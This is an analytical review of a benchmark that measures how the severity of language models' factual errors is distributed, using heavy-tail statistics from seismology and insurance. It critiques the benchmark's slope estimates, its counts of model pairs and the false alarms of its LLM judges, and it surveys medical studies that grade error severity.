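Chen and Wang illustrate this with the St. Petersburg paradox. A lottery pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected payout, so the expected payout is infinite, though few people would pay more than $20 to play. But if the organizer can pay at most $2³⁰ (about a billion dollars), the expected payout is only $31.

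Earthquake energy is a more extreme case. With b about 1 and c equal to 1.5, the exponent is 2/3. Each step up in magnitude has a tenth as many earthquakes, but each releases about 32 times as much energy, so together they release about three times as much. Kagan (1997), in *Earthquake Size Distribution and Earthquake Insurance*, points out that the total energy would be infinite unless the relation changed for the largest earthquakes, through either a sharp limit or a gradual taper.

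The location of the change is uncertain. *Time window to constrain the corner value of the global seismic-moment distribution* (Corral and Serra, 2019) found that worldwide data allow a tapered curve to turn down anywhere between magnitudes 8.6 and 10.2. With b = 1 and c = 1.5, the average energy per earthquake is about six times as large at the upper end of that range as at the lower end. The average is uncertain even though the slope is well known, because the average depends mainly on earthquakes that nobody has recorded.

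Insurers and banks face this problem when they multiply an expected number of losses by an average loss. Chen and Wang cite a 2004 study by Moscadelli of banks' *operational losses*, such as those from fraud and failed systems. The exponents for eight lines of business ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, and six were below 1, two of them significantly. In other studies, the exponent was estimated at 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and 0.6 to 1.5 for those from earthquakes.

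No bank can lose more money than exists, so the true mean must be finite. But if a modeller caps the losses, the result depends on where the cap is, and Chen and Wang warn that such corrections can mislead. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) describes many of the same cases but acknowledges that nobody can be sure an infinite-mean model generated any real dataset, even when it fits better than the alternatives.

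On a severity scale that stops at 4.0, the expected harm is always finite, but the worst answers can still account for much of it. Suppose each point of severity makes an answer ten times as harmful (c = 1) in the two invented models with slopes of 0.8 and 1.1. In the first, the 790 answers at 4.0 are 0.16% of the wrong answers but cause 35% of the harm. In the second, the 71 answers at 4.0 cause 11% of the harm. The first model causes about 3.5 times as much harm in total as the second. If the scale extended to 6.0 and the slopes held, total harm would be 2.8 times as large for the first model and 1.23 times as large for the second.

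All of this depends on c, which nobody has measured. Wang's scores are only ranks, so c can't be derived from them. If each point only doubled the harm (c about 0.3), answers scoring 0.5 or 1.0 would do about two-thirds of the harm even with a slope of 0.8. A deployer's claim that rare errors dominate the harm therefore depends on the value of c as well as on the model.

### Estimating the slope

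Wang calculates the slope with a formula that the seismologist Keiiti Aki published in *Maximum likelihood estimate of b in the formula log N=a-bM* (1965). If the counts fall steeply, most answers above the cutoff lie just above it, so their average score is close to the cutoff. With m̄ as that average, the version for half-point scores is

b = 0.434 / (m̄ − m₀ + 0.25)

The constant 0.434 is log₁₀ e. The 0.25 is half the distance between neighbouring scores and partly corrects for rounding. The table below applies the formula to the invented assistants A and B, which each give 300 wrong answers in 1,000.

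| Cutoff | A: answers at or above | A: slope | B: answers at or above | B: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 0.42 | 300 | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 75 | 0.75 | 30 | 1.13 |
| 2.5 | 30 | 0.77 | 5 | 0.79 |

A's slope nearly doubles when the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 2.0. At a cutoff of 2.5, the two assistants appear to have the same tail, though A has six times as many answers above it. The slopes at the 0.5 cutoff don't predict the counts well either. By the ratio formula, A should have 2.5 times as many catastrophic errors as B, but A has 12 and B has 2.

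*Variability of the b value in the Gutenberg–Richter distribution* (de Arcangelis, Lippiello and Godano, 2014) found that the estimated slope for real earthquakes in catalogues from several parts of the world also first falls and then rises as the cutoff increases. Wang uses the cutoff at which a straight line fits a model's scores best, provided at least 30 answers remain. This rule is reasonable for finding a straight stretch, but the slopes of two models may then describe different parts of the scale.

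Seismologists have argued for decades about whether differences in b between places and periods are real. Some think b is close to 1 everywhere. Marzocchi, Spassiani and colleagues (2019), in *How to be fooled searching for significant variations of the b-value*, list several ways Aki's formula can produce differences that have no physical cause. In one simulation, they generated 3.7 million earthquakes with a slope of exactly 1 and estimated the slope from the smaller earthquakes that preceded each large one. A standard test found a slope significantly below 1 in 23% of these groups, when it should have done so in 5%, partly because one strong earthquake in a group pulls the estimate down and makes a large earthquake more likely to follow. Marzocchi and colleagues recommend at least a thousand events per estimate, many more than Wang's minimum of 30.

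Two of their warnings apply to a scale with half-point steps and a maximum of 4.0. Wide steps make the slope estimate too low, even with the correction for half a step, and a short range between the cutoff and the maximum makes it too high. Suppose a model's count at each score is always 3.16 times the count half a point higher, which is a slope of 1. With unlimited data, Aki's formula would give 0.90 for a cutoff of 0.5, 0.94 for a cutoff of 2.5 and 1.00 for a cutoff of 3.0. The estimated slopes of two models with identical tails could therefore differ by 0.1 just because their cutoffs differ.

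The slope is also subject to chance. Its standard error is roughly b/√N, where N is the number of answers at or above the cutoff, so B's slope of 1.13 has a standard error of about 0.2. Wang increases the error further to allow for disagreement between judges, and calculates that two typical models in the benchmark need slopes about 0.25 apart for a test to detect the difference four times out of five. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out a factor of √2, but the figure of 0.25 includes it.) The gap between 0.8 and 1.1 would be just large enough. But the calculation covers only random error, and it applies only if each tail is straight. Marzocchi and colleagues advise researchers to check that the tail is straight before estimating b, and to explain what b means if the tail is curved.

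## What a benchmark of 21 models found

Wang built ERRORQUAKE to measure how much tails differ between real models. A language model wrote all 10,000 questions. An audit found that about 6% of them were at the wrong level of difficulty, most often because they were too easy for the hardest level. A more capable model rewrote these questions.

The 21 models come from ten families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek. The smallest have about 3 billion *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The largest have about 671 billion but use only 37 billion for each word they write. Fourteen of the models are *dense*, meaning they use all their parameters for every word. Each model answered every question once, in at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). That limit ruled out models that reason at length before answering, and the benchmark also omits proprietary models, so the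 results may not apply to the most capable assistants of 2026.

Two *judges*, language models that score other models' answers, graded each answer against a reference answer. If their scores were within one point of each other, the answer received the average. Otherwise a third judge scored it too, and the middle score counted. To check the judges, three expert raters scored 519 answers from 15 of the models, without knowing which model had written an answer or what the judges had given it. The slopes from the raters' scores put the 15 models in much the same order as the slopes from the judges' scores, with a *rank correlation* of 0.89. (A rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.)

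### Eighty-five pairs or thirty-one

Wang's main claim is that in 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models, the two models have matched accuracy but the 95% intervals for their slopes don't overlap. That count uses what the paper calls "human-consensus scoring". With the judges' scores alone, the count is 31. Going by the error rates in the full results, 119 pairs have matched accuracy, so 31 is about a quarter of them.

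The 85 pairs can't come from the raters' 519 answers. Fifteen models make only 105 pairs, and about 35 answers per model are too few to tell their slopes apart. A slope of 1 estimated from 35 answers has a standard error of at least 0.17, so the intervals of two such models would overlap unless their slopes differed by about 0.66. The highest and lowest slopes from the raters' scores, 1.27 and 0.72, differ by only 0.55.

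Elsewhere, Wang mentions human-consensus scores for 186,521 answers and refers the reader to an appendix, but that appendix compares the judges' results on 4,000 and 10,000 questions. Wang doesn't explain who produced the human-consensus scores or how. At one minute per answer, a single rater would need more than 3,000 hours to score 186,521 answers. The paper's main example of the 85 pairs, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, uses slopes from the judges' scores.

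A recount from the published slopes also gives 31 pairs. But 19 of them include DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemma-2-27B, the only two models whose slopes Wang fitted from a cutoff of 0.5, which makes a slope come out low. Both models have the same cutoff in only three of the 31 pairs.

Wang also repeated the comparison with one cutoff for all models. That gave 22 pairs at a cutoff of 1.5, 38 at 2.0 and 27 at 2.5, so there seem to be real differences in shape in the middle of the scale. At 3.0, where catastrophic errors begin, only two pairs remained, partly because few answers score that high. In a separate test of 11 chosen pairs, with a shared cutoff for each pair, two had significantly different slopes.

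The number of pairs also depends on how the two judges' scores are combined. In an earlier run on 4,000 questions, the usual rule gave 30 pairs, using only the first judge's scores gave 7, and using the lower of the two scores gave 58. The slopes also depend on the scale. When Wang merged the nine score levels into seven, the models' new ranking by slope had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with the original ranking. With five levels, the correlation was 0.16.

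Wang also argues from information theory that, once the error rate is known, a model's identity supplies another 1.56 bits of information about its slope. But each model has only one slope in the data, so its identity always determines the slope. The result would be above zero even with randomly assigned slopes.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both make errors in nearly 59% of their answers, and Wang gives their slopes as 0.655 and 1.122. If both tails were straight from 0.5 to the top of the scale at 4.0, DeepSeek-V3.2 would make about 12,100 catastrophic errors per million queries and Ministral-14B about 900. Without the cap at 4.0, the formula gives 13,500 and 920. Wang's table of expected counts lists 4,261 and 4,260, which match the observed rate of 17 catastrophic answers out of about 3,990 for each model.

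The table below lists the published counts and the slopes that Aki's formula gives for each cutoff. The slopes for the 0.5 cutoff and Ministral-14B's slope for the 1.5 cutoff come from Wang; the others are calculated from the counts.

| Severity score | DeepSeek-V3.2, per million | Ministral-14B, per million | DeepSeek-V3.2, slope from here | Ministral-14B, slope from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
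| 0.5 or above | 587,000 | 586,000 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 or above | 150,125 | 208,218 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 2.0 or above | 69,424 | 99,975 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 or above | 11,028 | 18,291 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| 3.0 or above | 4,261 | 4,260 | – | – |
| 3.5 or above | 501 | 752 | – | – |

Wang compares DeepSeek-V3.2's slope, estimated with a cutoff of 0.5, with Ministral-14B's slope, estimated with a cutoff of 2.5. When the cutoff is 0.5 for both, Ministral-14B has the smaller slope and so the heavier tail. At 1.5 and 2.0 the slopes are practically equal. At 2.5 DeepSeek-V3.2 has the smaller slope, but the difference of 0.19 is no larger than its standard error because the estimates are based on only 44 and 73 answers.

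Ministral-14B doesn't do better on the counts either, despite its supposedly light tail. It has more answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 at or above 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, and the same number at or above 3.0. At 3.5, one model has three answers and the other has two. The published slopes would lead a deployer to expect 13 times as many catastrophic errors from one model as from the other, but the deployer would get the same number from both.

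### Slopes and counts across all the models

In Wang's table of expected counts, the rank correlation between a model's slope and its number of catastrophic errors is about +0.1. It would be strongly negative if a small slope meant many catastrophic errors. The error rate is no better as a guide. Its rank correlation with the number of catastrophic errors is about −0.3, so models with more errors tend to have slightly fewer catastrophic ones.

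The table has no pair of models with matched accuracy whose expected numbers of catastrophic errors differ by an order of magnitude, though Wang writes that such models differ by that much. The largest gap at matched accuracy is between Gemma-3-4B, with 62,742 catastrophic errors per million, and EuroLLM-9B, with 17,766, a factor of 3.5. Tenfold gaps appear only at a threshold of 3.5, where Mistral-Small-4-119B has 2,503 per million and Qwen3-Next-80B has 250. Those rates come from ten answers and one answer. Two equally reliable models would split 11 such answers at least that unevenly about 1% of the time, and the table has 89 matched pairs, so the gap could be due to chance.

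The differences are much larger when the models compared don't have to match in accuracy. Gemma-3-4B makes about 20 times as many catastrophic errors as Llama-4-Maverick, which makes 3,012 per million. Llama-3.2-3B has the second-highest count, at 52,915 per million. Yet Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B have lower overall error rates than most of the other models, at 39% and 45%, while Llama-4-Maverick's is 55%. A deployer who picked the model with the fewest errors could therefore end up with many more catastrophic ones. This result doesn't depend on a slope, a cutoff or an assumption about the shape of the tail, and it supports Wang's advice to report severity alongside accuracy better than the 85 pairs do.

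### Small models and missing judges

The small models' low error rates may partly result from problems in grading. Wang reports that the second judge often failed to return a score, especially for small models. Only 95 of Phi-3.5-Mini's 4,000 answers received two scores.

The expected counts come from these first 4,000 questions, and subtracting them from the full results gives separate figures for the roughly 6,000 questions that Wang added later:

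| Model | Error rate, first 4,000 | Error rate, added questions | Catastrophic per million, first 4,000 | Catastrophic per million, added questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 39% | 68% | 62,700 | 22,600 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 66% | 52,900 | 17,000 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 34% | 62% | 17,800 | 10,500 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 62% | 17,200 | 9,900 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 29% | 65% | 13,900 | 12,100 |

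All five models made far more errors on the added questions but fewer catastrophic ones. Harder questions would not explain this, because they should raise both numbers and because Llama-3.1-8B's error rate hardly changed (61% and 62%).

A second judge for the added answers would likely explain the difference, though the paper doesn't give the share of them that received two scores. If one judge scores an answer 0 and the other scores it 1, the average of 0.5 counts as an error, although the first judge alone would have passed the answer. If the scores are 3 and 2, the average is 2.5, so the answer no longer counts as catastrophic even though one judge considered it so. Answers scored by a single judge should therefore show fewer errors but more catastrophic ones, as these models did on the first 4,000 questions.

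On the added questions, the small models err as often as the larger ones, so their apparent accuracy advantage disappears. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B still make the most catastrophic errors of the five models. A deployer can reasonably conclude that the smallest models make more catastrophic errors, but not that they make fewer errors overall.

One pair in the full results seems to support the claim of an order of magnitude. Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-Small-24B have similar error rates, 55.8% and 56.4%, but Gemma-3-4B gave 371 catastrophic answers and Mistral-Small-24B gave 41. Their slope intervals overlap, so this ninefold gap isn't among the 31 pairs. But Gemma-3-4B's 55.8% is an average of the 39% and 68% in the table. On the added questions alone, the two models' error rates differ by more than ten points, and the gap in catastrophic errors is about fivefold.

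Wang also compared the numbers of catastrophic errors without using slopes, and found significant differences in 58 pairs of models with matched accuracy. This tests the main claim better than checking whether slope intervals overlap, but it has the same weakness wherever one of the two models was missing its second judge.

### Forecasting hard questions from easy ones

It would help deployers a lot to predict catastrophic errors from small ones, which are much easier to collect. Wang tested this by fitting each model's slope to its errors on the two easiest levels of questions and using that slope to predict the number of catastrophic errors on the two hardest. Wang *pre-registered* the criteria for success, which means setting them before seeing the results. The rank correlation between predicted and actual counts had to be at least 0.75, and at least 65% of the predictions had to be within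 a factor of 1.5 of the actual count.

The forecast failed on both. The rank correlation was 0.443, which is probably better than chance but of little use for choosing a model. Only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5, and the other 17 were too low. Lowering the threshold from 3.0 to 2.5 raised the rank correlation to 0.637 but made the predicted counts less accurate, with only 1 of the 21 within a factor of 1.5.

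Wang attributes the failure to a change in level. The average slope is 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, so hard questions seem to raise the counts at every severity without changing the slope. That would explain why all the missed predictions were too low. But the slopes of individual models changed a lot. Ten models had a steeper slope on easy questions and 11 on hard ones, and the difference between the two slopes had a standard deviation of 0.22. Over a single point of severity, a change of that size alters the count by a factor of 1.6, which is more than the test allowed. Correcting the level would have fixed only some of the predictions, and a deployer would have to test the model on hard questions to find the right level anyway.

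Subject matter is no more reliable as a predictor. Law has the lightest tail on average, with a slope of 1.02, and finance the heaviest, with 0.84. Wang had expected law to be among the worst. But the models hardly agree on the order of the subjects, scoring 0.11 on a measure that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. A law firm therefore can't assume that its own model has a light tail on legal questions just because the average model does.

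### Do larger models have heavier tails?

Larger dense models have smaller slopes in Wang's results, with a rank correlation of −0.56 between size and slope. The correlation is −0.86 across 11 models when the slopes are calculated from the human raters' scores. This would be worrying, because it would mean that making models bigger makes their worst errors relatively more common.

The trend reverses when all the models have the same low cutoff, with a correlation of +0.84 at a cutoff of 1.5 and +0.79 at 0.5. Wang argues that both trends are real, because a slope from a low cutoff describes the bulk of the errors and one from a high cutoff describes the worst. On this reading, larger models make fewer small errors, but a higher fraction of their errors are catastrophic.

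The expected counts contradict the second half of that claim. Among the 14 dense models, the rank correlation between size and the number of catastrophic errors is about −0.85, so larger models have far fewer. Catastrophic errors are also a smaller fraction of larger models' errors. They make up between 5% and 16% of all errors for the five small models in the table above, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the other nine. Missing judges probably exaggerate the difference, but the fraction tends to fall with size among the other nine models too. In the appendix, Wang attributes the high counts of Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B to their small size and "correspondingly flat tails", which is the opposite of the trend in the main text.

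The slopes can show the opposite pattern because each describes only the errors at or above a model's cutoff. In the full results, the cutoff is 3.0 for all five small models. Their slopes therefore describe only how their catastrophic errors divide between 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, and would be the same if the models made ten times as many of these errors in the same proportions.

The trend may have little to do with size. In the full results, dense models with higher error rates have smaller slopes, with a rank correlation of −0.84. After allowing for the error rate, Wang finds that the correlation between size and slope shrinks to −0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with 14 models.

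### From wrong facts to invented ones

The three raters also sorted the 519 answers by type of error, and agreed closely. The most common type was *retrieval* error, in which the model gives a wrong fact in place of the right one. Retrieval accounted for 36% of errors and fabrication for 22%.

The mix of error types changes with severity. Among errors scoring from 0.5 to 1.0, 71% were retrieval errors and none were fabrications. Among those scoring from 2.0 to 4.0, 14% were retrieval errors and 39% were fabrications. Wang concludes that severe errors differ from mild ones in kind, not just in degree. This would be useful to a deployer because a remedy for wrong dates, such as giving the model access to a reference work, might do less to prevent invented court cases.

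The scale itself accounts for some of this shift, since a rater who follows it can't give an invented book a 1.0 or a wrong date a 4.0. The 39% figure doesn't support Wang's description of the catastrophic errors as predominantly fabrications, because it is not a majority and it covers all answers scored 2.0 or higher, most of which fall well short of catastrophic.

The mix of errors also seems to vary with model size. Retrieval errors made up 45% of errors in models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and fabrications made up 29% of errors in models with 24 billion or more. These percentages are rough because they are based on about 35 answers per model. A large model could also have a higher share of fabrications than a small one and still fabricate less often, if it makes fewer errors overall.

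### Graded severity in medicine

Medical researchers have used much more expert labour per question to grade the severity of errors. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) started from 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug, by the harm a patient could suffer if a doctor took an inappropriate action or left out a necessary one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians who rated that action agreed.

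Across 20 language models and four specialized clinical tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. That is 29,000 to 246,000 per million such cases, although Wu and colleagues caution that their rates are not the rates of real clinical events. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, a higher share than for any of the models.

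Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Wang's scale mostly describes false claims, so an accurate answer that leaves out an urgent test might get a low score on it. Wu and colleagues' overall ranking counts a severe harm as 24 mild ones and a moderate harm as eight mild ones. They chose these weights to keep the ranking stable, so the weights don't measure how much worse a severe error is.

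Other medical studies also suggest that models with similar error totals can carry very different risks. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-2, all now long out of date, made similar numbers of errors in medication plans for seven cases, with medians of 29, 32 and 34. Clinicians reported potentially life-threatening advice in 16% of their assessments of GPT-4, 39% for GPT-3.5 and 57% for Claude-2. Llama-2-70b made the most errors, with a median of 48, but clinicians reported potentially life-threatening advice in only 29% of its assessments. Seven cases is a very small sample, but the difference between GPT-4 and Claude-2 is too large to be explained by chance in the ratings.

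*IatroBench* (2026) shows an even wider gap between two models that look alike on another measure. It scores harm from what an answer recommends separately from harm from what it leaves out. A benchmark that scored only harmful recommendations would rate Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large almost equally safe, with averages of 0.60 and 0.61. But 97.7% of Llama 4 Maverick's answers scored 2 or more for harmful omissions, against 16.7% of Mistral Large's.

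A model can have a high share of severe errors and still make few of them. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) had medical raters check 50 simulated conversations per model about preparing for a colonoscopy. OpenAI's o3 made the fewest errors, 17, but 65% of them were harmful, meaning they could lead to a cancelled procedure or endanger the patient. Mistral Large made 114 errors, of which 32% were harmful. But o3 was still much safer for patients, because 4.3% of its answers contained a harmful error, compared with 13.1% for Mistral Large.

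Models can also differ less in their rates of severe errors than in their overall error rates. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) gave five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which mentioned something that doesn't exist, such as an invented treatment protocol. The share of answers with any unsupported content ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Llama 3.3, and most of that difference came from citations that the researchers couldn't trace. The share with an error that could change a patient's treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%, and no two models differed significantly. Allaf and Ozcan point out that the models may still differ in safety, because 100 questions gave them only a 56% chance of detecting a difference of six points. But choosing between these models by their overall error rates would mainly have meant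 choosing the one with fewer untraceable citations.

The models in *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* are more recent, and their errors were milder. Sixteen of 120 answers contained a factual error, and no error reached the top grade of severity. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave nine of the 16, four of them with moderate errors, while GPT-5.4 Thinking gave none. With only 24 answers per model, the test could easily have missed an error that occurs once in a hundred answers.

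Training can change the severity of failures as well as their number. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI compared models trained to refuse dangerous requests with models trained by a newer method to give as much help as is safe. A language model graded the unsafe answers on a four-level scale of harm. With the newer method, a smaller share of these answers fell in the two higher levels and a larger share in the two lower ones.

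Errors do not always become rarer as they become more severe. *HALAS* (2026) examined speech-recognition systems that insert words nobody spoke, and a language model sorted the insertions into minor, moderate and severe. Moderate insertions were the least common for every system. Severe ones, which contradict or change the speaker's meaning, made up more than 25% of the insertions for some systems and more than 38% for others. Extending a straight line from the minor and moderate cases would have underestimated the number of severe ones.

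## How scoring mistakes distort counts of rare errors

Wang's expected counts come from the judges' scores, so they include good answers that the judges wrongly scored 3.0 or above and leave out catastrophic answers that the judges scored too low. These mistakes rarely cancel out. When catastrophic errors are rare, most of the answers counted as catastrophic can be false alarms, even if the judge is accurate.

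### Why false alarms outnumber rare errors

Suppose 1,000 of a million answers are truly catastrophic, meaning that a careful expert would score them 3.0 or above. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of these answers that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of the other answers that it leaves unflagged, and its *false-positive rate* is the share it wrongly flags, so a specificity of 99% means a false-positive rate of 1%.

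A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% sounds reliable. It flags 900 of the 1,000 catastrophic answers, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990 false alarms. The count comes to 10,890 per million, almost 11 times the true number. Only 8% of the flagged answers are catastrophic. This share is the *positive predictive value*, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula:

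positive predictive value = sensitivity × true rate / (sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

The same judge would work well for a common error. If 300,000 answers in a million contained the error, the judge would flag 270,000 of them and 7,000 answers that didn't, so 97% of its flags would be right. A judge that measures the overall error rate well can therefore be nearly useless for counting catastrophic errors.

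Better sensitivity would hardly help with the rare error, since catching all 1,000 catastrophic answers would add only 100 to the count. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would remove about 9,000 false alarms, but the remaining ones would still make up slightly more than half of the flagged answers.

### Two catastrophic answers in a pilot

In a pilot study, Wang had an expert score 100 answers from three models and compared the results with the judges' scores. For scores of 3.0 or above, the judges had a sensitivity of 1.00, a specificity of 0.929 and a positive predictive value of 0.222. With 100 answers, these figures are possible only if the expert considered two answers catastrophic and the judges flagged both of them, along with seven of the other 98.

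The estimate of perfect sensitivity is therefore based on two answers. A judge that misses half of all catastrophic errors would still have a 25% chance of catching both.

The seven false alarms are a bigger problem. They give a false-positive rate of 7.1%, or 71,000 per million, which is higher than the highest catastrophic count in Wang's table, 62,742 for Gemma-3-4B. At the pilot's rate, the judges would have flagged more answers from a model that never made a catastrophic error than they flagged from any of the 21 models. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 3.5% to 14%, but even 3.5% is higher than the share of answers flagged for 19 of the models.

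The false-positive rate on the benchmark must therefore be lower than in the pilot, at least for most models. For example, the judges flagged just under 1% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, so they can't have wrongly flagged much more than 1% of its acceptable ones. The pilot's answers were probably unusual, since the judges flagged 9% of them, compared with an average of 1.2% across the models in the table. Perhaps Wang picked more high-scoring answers for the pilot, or used models with many catastrophic errors.

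If Wang did pick more high-scoring answers, the positive predictive value is a better guide to the benchmark than the specificity. At a positive predictive value of two in nine, about 2,200 of Llama-3.1-8B's 9,750 flagged answers per million would be real catastrophic errors. But that share is based on only nine answers, so the number could plausibly be anywhere from 600 to 5,300.

These figures also leave out any catastrophic errors the judges missed. The expert found none among the 91 unflagged answers in the pilot. If one in 200 unflagged answers were catastrophic, a sample of 91 would contain none about 63% of the time, and the missed errors would add almost 5,000 per million.

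### A correction that gives a negative count

Epidemiologists have a standard way to correct a count for a test's mistakes. The share of answers a judge flags consists of correct detections and false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* does step by step, gives

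true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Llama-3.1-8B, the pilot's figures give (0.00975 + 0.929 − 1) / (1 + 0.929 − 1) = −0.066, or −66,000 catastrophic errors per million queries. The result is negative for all 21 models, including Gemma-3-4B, where it is about −9,000.

In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, a letter about surveys of COVID-19 infection, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) object that the formula often produces negative rates and treats the test's accuracy as known, when researchers have to estimate it from data. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapt the formula to language-model judges and add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in those estimates. They replace negative values with 0. A corrected count of 0 for Llama-3.1-8B would be evidence only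 that the pilot's specificity doesn't fit the benchmark, not that the model makes no catastrophic errors.

So the pilot can't reliably correct Wang's counts, and the raw counts may be several times too high. Wang accepts that they are inflated but argues that this doesn't affect the comparison between models, because the judges don't treat particular models more harshly.

### Do judges make the same mistakes on every model?

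If the judges had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate for every model, the models would still be ranked correctly by catastrophic errors, apart from sampling error, but the ratios between their counts would be wrong. Suppose two models make 1,000 and 4,000 catastrophic errors per million queries, and the judges catch all of them but also flag 1% of the other answers as catastrophic. The judges would count about 11,000 and 14,000, so the second model would appear to make only 27% more catastrophic errors than the first, when it actually makes four times as many.

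The ranking can also be wrong if the false-positive rate differs between models. Suppose two models each make 2,000 catastrophic errors per million queries. If the judges wrongly flagged 0.5% of one model's acceptable answers and 1% of the other's, the models would get counts of about 7,000 and 12,000.

Wang's evidence comes from an audit of 340 answers that the judges had scored 2.0, 20 from each of 17 models. An expert considered 47.9% of the scores right and 18.5% debatable. The other 33.5% were *overcalls*, answers that deserved 0 or 0.5. The share of overcalls ranged from 15% to 55% across models, which suggests that the judges did not treat the models equally.

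But with 20 answers per model, 15% is three answers and 55% is 11. If every model had the same overcall rate of 33.5%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of seven or eight answers between the highest and lowest of 17 models, and the actual gap was eight. The audit therefore doesn't show that the judges treat models differently, but 20 answers per model are too few to rule out large differences. The 95% interval is 5% to 36% for the lowest model and 34% to 74% for the highest.

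The audit also covers the wrong part of the scale. It includes no answers scored 3.0 or above and none that the judges scored too low.

Judges may overcall some models' answers more often than others'. Typical overcalls were correct answers buried in caveats, or answers that called a ruler a king where the reference answer said emperor. Wang found that judges overcall wordy answers more often, so a wordy model would probably get more overcalls than a terse one.

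*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge that treats two models differently can reverse their ranking. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points lower.

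Mistral Large, the judge, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when Gemma had written them than when Qwen had. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared estimate of the judge's accuracy made the comparison worse. It put Gemma 33 points below Qwen, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Correcting each model's scores separately removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 63.5 points below Qwen to 52.8 points above.

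The shared correction also failed on mathematics questions, where the judge's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two models. It put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model it scores. These tests covered ordinary right and wrong answers, but small differences in false-positive rate matter even more when counting rare errors.

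### Agreement among judges and among people

Two judges often gave the same answer quite different scores. Across 60,568 answers with two scores, Wang reports an *intraclass correlation* of 0.374 for a single judge and 0.545 for the average of two. This measure is roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, not from the choice of judge or noise.

The human raters agreed better, with an intraclass correlation of 0.66 for one rater and 0.85 for the average of three. Part of this advantage may arise because Wang drew the 519 human-rated answers from five bands of severity, and the intraclass correlation tends to be higher when answers differ more. People also overcall, and Wang estimates that they do so 13.7% of the time at a score of 2.0.

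Averaging three judges instead of two would raise the figure to about 0.64, but it would remove only the mistakes that differ from judge to judge. If all the judges mistake caveats for errors, averaging their scores won't correct that. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that language-model judges tend to avoid extreme categories, so they may also all score severe errors too low. On Wang's scale, some invented court cases could then score below 3.0.

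### Where to spend 2,000 human checks

Suppose a team tests an assistant on 20,000 questions and a judge flags 200 answers as catastrophic, which gives a raw count of 10,000 per million. The team has the resources for people to check 2,000 answers.

The simplest plan is to ignore the judge and have people check 2,000 randomly chosen answers. This assumes only that the human verdicts are right. But if the true rate is about 2,550 per million, the team will find only about five catastrophic answers, and its estimate will typically be off by 44%.

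It can do better by checking all 200 flagged answers and a random 1,800 of the rest. Suppose it gets these results:

| Judge's verdict | Answers | Checked by people | Catastrophic when checked | Estimated catastrophic in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 19,800 | 1,800 | 1 | 11 |
| Total | 20,000 | 2,000 | 41 | 51 |

Each unflagged answer that the team checks represents 11 unflagged answers, so the one catastrophic answer in that group counts as 11. This brings the total to 51 in 20,000, or 2,550 per million, about a quarter of the raw count. The typical error in this estimate is now about 25%. The team would need to check about 6,300 randomly chosen answers to get the same precision.

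Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from that one unflagged answer. The estimate would have been 2,000 per million if the team had found no such answers, and 3,100 if it had found two. Checking only the flagged answers would have taken less work, but the team could not have estimated how many catastrophic errors the judge missed.

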